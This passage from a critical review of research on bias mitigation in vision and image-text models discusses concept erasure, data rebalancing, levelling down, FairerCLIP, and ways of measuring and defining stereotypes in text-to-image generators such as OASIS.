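Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) later dropped the simplification in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method, Obliviator, uses the full HSIC, which has no closed-form solution here, and removes the attribute gradually. In each round, a small encoder lowers the dependence on S while preserving information about Y and the original representation. An eigenvalue step then selects functions that keep the useful information and have no covariance with S, and passes them to the next round. Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on language models, not on images.

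To check for leaks, they trained ten classifiers to recover S and reported the most accurate. Obliviator reduced this accuracy to about chance. On fine-tuned representations from the language model BERT, the best earlier methods left it 12 to 14 points above chance. In one test of a simpler encoder, neural networks did no better than chance, but a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) still recovered S with about 80% accuracy, so an adversary's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone.

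How much erasure reduced the accuracy of predicting Y depended heavily on the data. In one experiment, Y was whether a tweet was happy or sad, and S was whether it was in African-American or Standard American English, which stands for race in the dataset. Akbari and colleagues varied how strongly the two were correlated. At 80%, for example, four fifths of happy tweets and one fifth of sad tweets were in African-American English. The table shows how accurately sentiment could be predicted before erasure, and after erasure had reduced the accuracy for dialect to 55%. The last column is a rough ceiling, explained below.

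| Happy tweets in African-American English | Before | After | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | none |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 75.0% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |

In the 80% sample, anyone who knows the sentiment can guess the dialect correctly 80% of the time. If a sentiment classifier with accuracy a makes errors equally often in both dialects, its output predicts the dialect with accuracy 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). For this to stay at 55%, a can be at most 58.3%. If the dialect accuracy comes from data with the same skew, the correlation in the sample explains almost the whole loss at 70% and 80%. At 60%, the method lost about five points more than necessary.

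Boddeti sums up the work in his talk by saying that "erasure has an unavoidable cost", but Akbari and colleagues are more careful in the paper. When profession labels were available, erasing gender from a DeepSeek language model's representations of short biographies only mildly reduced the accuracy of predicting people's professions. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the cost reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link in the real world. They also cannot guarantee that their method finds the best possible erasure.

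### Rebalancing the data

A third family of methods changes the training set rather than the model. The dataset from the first section has 200 blond women, 200 other women, 50 blond men and 200 other men. Resampling could keep 50 images from each group, which removes the correlation between gender and hair colour but discards 450 of the 650 images. Reweighting could count each blond man four times, which keeps every image but adds no new faces. A large network can memorise 50 faces, so the extra weight may have little effect once the network classifies them all correctly.

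Generating images avoids both problems in principle. Some methods use a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces realistic synthetic images, to create new combinations of attributes, such as more blond men. Others edit existing data. For example, StillMix, a method for action recognition, takes frames that reveal the action and mixes them into other training videos, so that the background no longer reliably predicts the action.

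In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) used held-out images to find the group with the lowest accuracy, then used a GAN to make more varied training images for that group. On CelebA, this was the only method they tested that improved accuracy for disadvantaged groups. It depends on good synthetic images, and they suspect that unsuitable ones could make a classifier worse for everyone.

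### Adjusting scores and losses

The last family of methods changes the model's outputs or its training objective. Score adjustment changes the decision threshold for each group without altering the trained network. Like Sharma and colleagues' rule, it requires knowing each person's group, which a vision system may have to guess. For instance, one method for image search predicts the gender of the people in the results and then picks a balanced subset.

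Some methods reduce bias during training by adding a penalty for unfairness to the usual loss. The penalty can be, for example, the gap in equal opportunity between men and women, and a weight sets how much it counts. Zietlow and colleagues trained a series of CelebA classifiers with such a penalty. As the weight increased, the equal opportunity gap shrank and overall accuracy fell, as expected from a trade-off, but accuracy for the worst-off group also fell.

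### Levelling down

Philosophers and lawyers call it levelling down when a gap closes because the better-off group does worse. Zietlow and colleagues found a more extreme case, where every group did worse. The invented figures below, for two groups of equal size, show why the usual measures can hide this.

| Classifier | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
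| Ordinary training | 95% | 85% | 10 | 90% |
| Errors shifted from B to A | 90% | 88% | 2 | 89% |
| Levelled down | 82% | 80% | 2 | 81% |

Both fairer classifiers have a smaller gap and lower average accuracy, so a paper that reports only those two numbers could present either as a successful trade-off. Even a classifier that guesses at random would close the gap completely. Only the classifier in the second row helps group B. The one in the third row raises B's error rate from 15% to 20%.

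Zietlow and colleagues attribute the limited effect of fairness penalties in vision to the size of the networks. A small model makes many errors on its training data, so a penalty can shift errors from one group to another. A large vision network classifies nearly every training image correctly, so the accuracy gap between groups is close to zero in training and the penalty has little to correct. The gap on new images depends on how well the network generalises for each group, which can't be measured on the training data. Penalties and other fixes can still reduce the measured gap by making the network worse overall. They recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group and using held-out data to improve it.

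*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that most group definitions of fairness require equality without specifying at what level. Levelling down is then often the most accurate way to satisfy the definition. It doesn't always happen, for example when a model is too simple to treat the groups differently, but large vision networks usually aren't that simple.

The survey cites Zietlow and colleagues only for their use of GANs and does not mention their finding of levelling down. This is a serious omission because the finding affects how to read the results of many of the methods the survey lists. It is also surprising, since Guha Balakrishnan co-wrote both papers.

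### How the survey chooses and compares methods

The survey's main table of methods lists well over 100 references by task and sensitive attribute, but gives no results. A practitioner who wants to reduce gender bias in a face classifier will find a dozen references in the relevant row, with no indication of which to try first. The survey also gives no rule for which studies it included. *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022) counts 95 methods and does state its criterion, though the criterion is broad. A method had to make neural models fairer in vision and language research.

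The survey names four works as state-of-the-art approaches to fair representation learning, and three of them come from Boddeti's group. The fourth is the HSIC method by Quadrianto and colleagues, which Sadeghi and colleagues had already ranked below their own. The group's methods may well be the best available, but the group itself made most of the comparisons that put them ahead. In the U-FaTE paper, for instance, Dehdashtian and colleagues describe both adversarial methods and gradient-based HSIC as unstable or suboptimal, partly based on their own experiments.

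The survey's categories also overlap. U-FaTE and FairerCLIP, the group's method for image-text models, appear under both representation learning and loss terms. The survey cites the same paper for an HSIC method and for a face recognition loss tuned by reinforcement learning. The HSIC citation should probably be to Quadrianto.

### What independent comparisons found

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2020) was an early comparison of methods for reducing bias. Wang and colleagues converted some of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to greyscale so that colour was correlated with the object shown. Adversarial training did poorly, and the best method trained separate classifiers for colour and greyscale images on top of shared features.

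Researchers have since built common tools for such tests, including *VB-Mitigator* (2025), an open-source framework. The most relevant benchmark is NH-Fair, from Tan, Hu and Zhang's *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026). They ran a dozen methods on seven image datasets, covering faces, people in everyday scenes, skin lesions and birds. They also carefully tuned the settings for ordinary training, a step they say earlier studies often neglected. A method achieved fairness without harm if it narrowed the accuracy gap between groups and left no group worse off than ordinary training did.

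Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat the well-tuned baseline. Combining standard data augmentations, such as random changes to the training images, consistently improved parity without reducing accuracy. This fits Zietlow and colleagues' argument that better generalisation is what helps the worst-off group. The optimiser (the algorithm that updates the network), its learning rate and the pre-trained weights also affected fairness, while network depth and batch size mattered less. Tan and colleagues advise developers to try augmentation before specialised algorithms.

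However, Tan and colleagues chose their baseline in a slightly unusual way, using group labels. They found the highest accuracy that any training run reached for each of the two groups, then picked the run that came closest to both figures. This favours models that work well for both groups. A developer who tunes only for average accuracy could end up with a less fair model, which a specialised method might help more. The result is still useful because choosing between training runs is easy, but the comparison is partly between two ways of using group labels.

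The no-harm test also suits some goals better than others. A method designed for demographic parity must lose some accuracy when base rates differ, so it can fail the test even when it works as intended. If the labels are biased, some of the measured harm may not be real. Someone who publishes a representation may want a guarantee that no later classifier can recover gender from it, which a well-tuned classifier for one task does not provide.

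None of the methods in NH-Fair uses HSIC or the closed-form solver. The benchmark is good evidence against assuming that a debiasing method will help, but it doesn't show whether the methods the survey ranks highest would have done better.

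## Fairness in image-text, generative and multimodal models

Most of the methods in the previous section train or adjust a model for one task. CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to texts, can take on a new task without further training. Developers often use it as it is, with whatever biases it has.

### How CLIP classifies and where its biases go

CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them so that the representations of a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction. To classify a photograph, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the photograph and each caption, which is 1 if their representations point the same way. The class whose caption scores highest is the output. The scores are often very close, say 0.27 and 0.25, so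 a small influence from the background can change the result.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, points out that any developer can define a class and the model will return some result. This explains the "criminal" labels in the LAION audits, because the model matches a portrait to the closest of the captions it is given, even though a portrait doesn't show whether someone is a criminal.

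Many text-to-image models use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, and many multimodal models use its image encoder to answer questions about pictures. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, describe the text encoder as the first place where bias enters an image generator. Developers often leave the encoder unchanged when they train the generator, so if it places "doctor" close to "man", the rest of the system starts from that association.

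It is less clear how much of the bias survives further training. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of bias transfer in CLIP, cites earlier work which found that pre-training bias affected fine-tuned vision models only when the fine-tuning data was scarce or biased. Zero-shot use involves no fine-tuning, so nothing corrects the original bias.

When Dehdashtian and colleagues compared more than 100 CLIP models for the U-FaTE paper, those trained on a web collection called CommonPool tended to be fairer, while those trained on another, DataComp, tended to be more accurate. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) found more bias in OpenCLIP, an open-source version, than in OpenAI's original CLIP.

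### FairerCLIP

FairerCLIP leaves CLIP frozen and adds two mappings, one for its image representations and one for its text representations. Dehdashtian and colleagues choose the mappings that maximise

Dep(Z, Y) − τ₁ · Dep(Z, S) + Dep(T, Y) − τ₂ · Dep(T, S) + τ₃ · Dep(Z, T)

Z and T are the new representations of the image and the text, and Dep is the simplified dependence measure from the previous section. The first four terms keep information about the target attribute, Y, and remove information about the sensitive attribute, S. The last term keeps images close to their captions because zero-shot classification depends on that closeness.

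FairerCLIP can solve exactly for the best image mapping when the text mapping is fixed, and vice versa, so it alternates between the two. This doesn't guarantee the best possible pair, but training is fast. On CelebA it took 222 seconds, compared with 1,878 to 20,602 seconds for five other methods.

When true labels are missing, FairerCLIP uses CLIP's zero-shot predictions as pseudo-labels. After each round, it predicts Y again from the improved representations, but it keeps the original predictions of S because the new representations contain less and less information about S. In one CelebA test, updating the predictions of Y raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) from 81.1% to 86.1%.

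The table shows worst-group accuracy without training labels. In Waterbirds, the type of bird correlates with the background. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the sensitive attribute is sex. Orth-Cali, a competing method, removes biased directions only from the text representations.

| CLIP model and dataset | Unmodified CLIP | Orth-Cali | FairerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 45.3% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
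| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 72.8% | 76.1% | 86.1% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 39.6% | 74.0% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 75.9% | 82.2% | 80.4% |

With ViT-L/14, average accuracy also rose slightly on both datasets, so the fairness gain did not come from lowering accuracy overall. With ResNet-50, Orth-Cali did better than FairerCLIP on CelebA. When the methods could train on true labels, FairerCLIP fell further behind on the same task, with 81.5% against 89.9% for the best competitor. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50's features, which contain less information about the target.

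FairerCLIP can work without ground-truth labels, which the survey describes as a distinguishing feature, but Orth-Cali doesn't need them either. The FairerCLIP paper makes the narrower claim that its method works both with and without labels. In their experiments, Dehdashtian and colleagues followed earlier studies in assuming that the validation data had sensitive labels, which they used to tune settings and select models. A developer without these labels could not choose τ₁ and τ₂ this way or check whether the worst-off group had benefited.

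FairerCLIP also did well at predicting high cheekbones with sex as the sensitive attribute, the paper's example of intrinsic dependence. After training with true labels on ViT-L/14 features, it had an equal opportunity gap of 0.005 points and an accuracy of 83.8%. The closest competitor had a gap of 6.3 points at about the same accuracy. According to the paper, most other methods seem to amplify CLIP's original bias, since unmodified CLIP had a gap of only 2.8 points. But unmodified CLIP's accuracy was 48.8%, about chance level, so its small gap is not very informative.

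### Prompts, guidance and entangled attributes

A text-to-image model turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, using the prompt to determine the content. Dehdashtian and colleagues divide methods for making the results more diverse into two groups. Prompt engineering changes the text, for example by asking for "a female doctor" half the time. Guidance changes the generation process, for example by pushing each step slightly towards images of women. The papers the survey cites for guidance are about controlling images in general, not specifically about fairness.

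Prompt engineering works even if a developer can't inspect the model's internals. But Smith and colleagues call it a superficial patch, because it leaves the model's associations in place and makes users responsible for fairness.

According to the survey, neither approach gives fine control, because attributes are entangled. If most of the female doctors in a model's training images are young, its representation of a female doctor will include youth, and asking for more women will also produce more young people.

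In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) measured how reducing one bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4 affects others. They used an existing method to reduce eight kinds of bias, one at a time, in images of 26 occupations. It usually reduced the targeted bias, but made other biases worse in over 29% of cases. In another test, making images of athletes more ethnically diverse reduced gender diversity, because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men. Their method, InterMit, estimates these effects in advance and lets users decide which biases matter most.

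In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 8,000 images of objects such as cars and laptops, using prompts like "laptop for women". In 26.6% of the combinations of object, model and group, all 20 images shared an attribute, such as a rose gold case. Prompts meant to reduce bias narrowed the differences between groups but also reduced the variety within each group.

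Some newer methods change the text representation instead of the words. *FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) edits CLIP's representation of the prompt to remove the directions that separate demographic groups. This made the images more balanced but moderately reduced their quality and faithfulness to the prompt. Fu and colleagues also had to add some demographic variation back as noise, because the method could otherwise produce overly neutral people, such as men who looked feminine.

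Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, argue that changing the text is not enough, because the part of the model that generates the image also adds bias. Many older guidance methods are hard to apply to newer models, which no longer have the components those methods rely on. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 process text and image together in the same layers. Chen and colleagues found that a few of these layers account for much of the bias, and they adjust only those, during a limited part of generation. In their tests, this improved diversity while preserving image quality.

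### OASIS and the meaning of a stereotype

To decide whether such methods succeed, researchers need to know what a fair set of images would look like. The survey says that generative models have no formal definition of fairness. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, have since proposed a definition of stereotyping. They argue that a stereotype is an overgeneralisation, so only an excess over the real world should count:

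stereotype score = max(0, share of images with the attribute − real-world share)

They generated 2,000 images for each nationality with each of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. They used ChatGPT to suggest attributes and a CLIP model to detect them in the images. When asked for an Iranian person, FLUX.1 drew a turban in 38.2% of images. They put the real rate at 0.2%, so FLUX.1 scored 38.0 points. Stable Diffusion 3 drew turbans in 69% of images and scored 68.8. Under a measure that treated an even split as ideal, FLUX.1's turban rate would be too low.

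The authors also tested prompts that combine a nationality with a profession. Stable Diffusion 3 drew men in 78% of images for "doctor", 98% for "Indian doctor" and 100% for "Iranian doctor". Boddeti's slides attribute the first two figures to FLUX.1, but in the paper FLUX.1 goes from 93% to 100%. The authors suspect that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 balanced their images of doctors after public criticism, and that the improvement didn't carry over to more specific prompts. If so, balancing the data is a limited remedy, because nobody can collect enough images for every combination.

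These figures give only the share of men, and the paper doesn't compare them with the real proportions of male doctors in India and Iran. A share of 98% or 100% is probably too high, but the rise from 78% isn't enough to establish a stereotype by the paper's own definition.

OASIS also tracks when an attribute appears during generation. At each step, it compares the model's change to the image with the direction that separates, say, "old" from "young". Most of the stereotyped attributes emerged early and changed little after step 20. For an Iranian person, estimates of the finished image made from the first step showed a turban and beard even when the final image had neither.

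A model can have a low stereotype score and still lack variety, for example if it draws the same male doctor and the same female doctor over and over. OASIS therefore has a separate measure of variation along each attribute. Stable Diffusion 3 tended to score low on this measure, even where it had reduced stereotypes.

### How far to trust the scores

The stereotype score is only as accurate as the real-world rates it uses, and several of these are guesses. Where statistics were hard to find, the authors treated the attribute as a choice and assumed a rate of 50%. They did this for Mexicans wearing sombreros, Indians wearing a tilak or bindi (marks on the forehead), and Iranians in traditional clothes. Stable Diffusion 3 generated sombreros in 17.6% of its images of Mexicans, which is below 50%, so it scored zero. If the real rate were 1%, it would have scored 16.6. The 50% assumption is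 also an even split, which the authors reject for turbans.

They also report that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with fewer internet users. They base this on three countries, which are, from most to fewest users, India, Mexico and Iran. FLUX.1 doesn't fit the pattern in the paper's main table of scores. Its highest score for Mexico is 59.7, compared with 49.5 for Iran, and its average over the five listed attributes is also slightly higher for Mexico.

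Using CLIP to label the images is another weakness, because CLIP has its own biases. The labels came from an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B. In a check on CelebA, the model was 99% accurate for gender and 96% for hats, but only 83% for beards. The paper reports no accuracy for turbans or sombreros, and photographs of celebrities may be easier or harder to label than generated faces. If the model wrongly detected a turban in 5% of images without one, a generator that never drew turbans would still score 4.8. Errors of this size could explain some of the small scores, but hardly a score of 38.

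### Rival definitions

Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) define fairness for image generators differently in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*. They measure how far each group's share of the generated images falls above or below its share of a reference population, and report the largest difference. The groups include combinations such as older Black women. Depending on the prompt, the reference can be an equal mix of groups or real-world statistics. For example, they would not expect women in images of athletes at the 2022 men's World Cup.

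The table applies three definitions to figures from the OASIS paper, all in percentage points. The fourth column shows the OASIS score, the fifth uses the simplest version of proportional representation, and the last uses an even split as the ideal.

| Images | Share generated | Real rate used | Excess over real rate | Distance from real rate | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranians in turbans, FLUX.1 | 38.2 | 0.2 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 11.8 |
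| Indian men, FLUX.1 | 31.6 | 51 | 0 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Mexicans in sombreros, Stable Diffusion 3 | 17.6 | 50 (assumed) | 0 | 32.4 | 32.4 |

The second row shows a problem with counting only excesses. FLUX.1 drew far too few Indian men, but the score for "man" is zero. If the list had included "woman", the same images would have scored 19.4, so the result depends on which stereotypes ChatGPT suggests. In the third row, proportional representation would do even worse than OASIS if it used the same assumed rate, because it would require more sombreros. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the reference population is a main challenge.

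*BioPro* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a "difference-aware" definition of fairness that does not depend on real-world rates. A neutral prompt such as "doctor" should produce equal numbers of men and women, while "a female doctor" should still produce a woman. This is easier to check, but it treats equal numbers as ideal even when the real proportions differ. If 60% of real doctors were men, a model that drew men 60% of the time would satisfy OASIS but fail this test.

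The field hasn't settled on one of these definitions. In their 2026 review, Smith and colleagues found three main types: equal representation, agreement with real-world statistics, and equal image quality for all groups. They also found that many studies set a target without saying how close results must come to it. OASIS has the same gap, since its definition allows for a margin but its experiments report only the scores.

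### Progress on the survey's other open problems

Dehdashtian, Boddeti and colleagues write that the debiasing literature has rarely studied zero-shot and few-shot use. That is truer of few-shot use, because the CLIP methods the survey lists, including FairerCLIP, were mostly designed for zero-shot classification and image search. BioPro and FairImagen have since extended the approach to generators without retraining the underlying model. They still need some preparation. BioPro's captioning version, for example, learns how the model represents gender from 5,000 synthetic images of each gender. This preparation is different from few-shot use, where a model is given a handful of examples of a new task. FairerCLIP's smallest experiment used the 597 portraits of the Chicago Face Database and left a gap of 21.8 points between average and worst-group accuracy, compared with 53.7 for one competitor.

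The survey also says that no single measure of fairness covers the many tasks these models perform. Some criteria have been applied to more than one task. Proportional representation began as a measure for image search before Jung and colleagues applied it to generators, and Lin and colleagues use the same three requirements for captions and generated images: fairness in neutral cases, respect for explicit gender, and preservation of other content. The tests still differ by task. A caption can avoid gender by using "person", but Lin and colleagues assume that a picture of someone has to show a man or a woman, so they require equal numbers of each in generated images.

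The usual definitions of fairness also require a fixed list of labels, while people can ask these models about anything. OASIS lets a language model propose the attributes. Choi and colleagues chose four attributes themselves and had GPT-4o find four more for each combination of object and model by looking at sample images. A human check confirmed 92.3% of the values GPT-4o then assigned. This approach made it possible to measure unexpected patterns. For example, objects drawn for no one in particular most resembled those drawn for middle-aged and White people. The study also covered more recent generators than OASIS did, including GPT Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro. The demographic groups still came from a fixed list of three ages, two genders and four ethnicities.

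Finally, the survey found little work on fairness in large multimodal models, such as GPT-4V and LLaVA, which can describe pictures and answer questions about them. Researchers now have several benchmarks for measuring bias in these models. Choi and colleagues cite VisoGender and GenderBias-VL, which have shown demographic bias in tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to and answering questions about images. NH-Fair, the 2026 benchmark from the previous section, covers large vision-language models as well as conventional classifiers.

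BioPro is a method for correcting gender bias in models such as LLaVA-1.5, which described a skateboarder whose gender was unclear as "a young man". To develop BioPro, Lin and colleagues compared the model's representations of pairs of images that differed only in gender, and used the differences to find the directions that encode gender. Removing those directions changed the description to "a person". To avoid erasing gender where it is visible, BioPro skips images with a strong gender signal, so the model still described a woman on the phone as "a woman". This works only if the strength of the signal reflects what is visible. A model that strongly associates skateboards with men could produce a strong signal for an ambiguous picture, and BioPro would then leave the mistake uncorrected.
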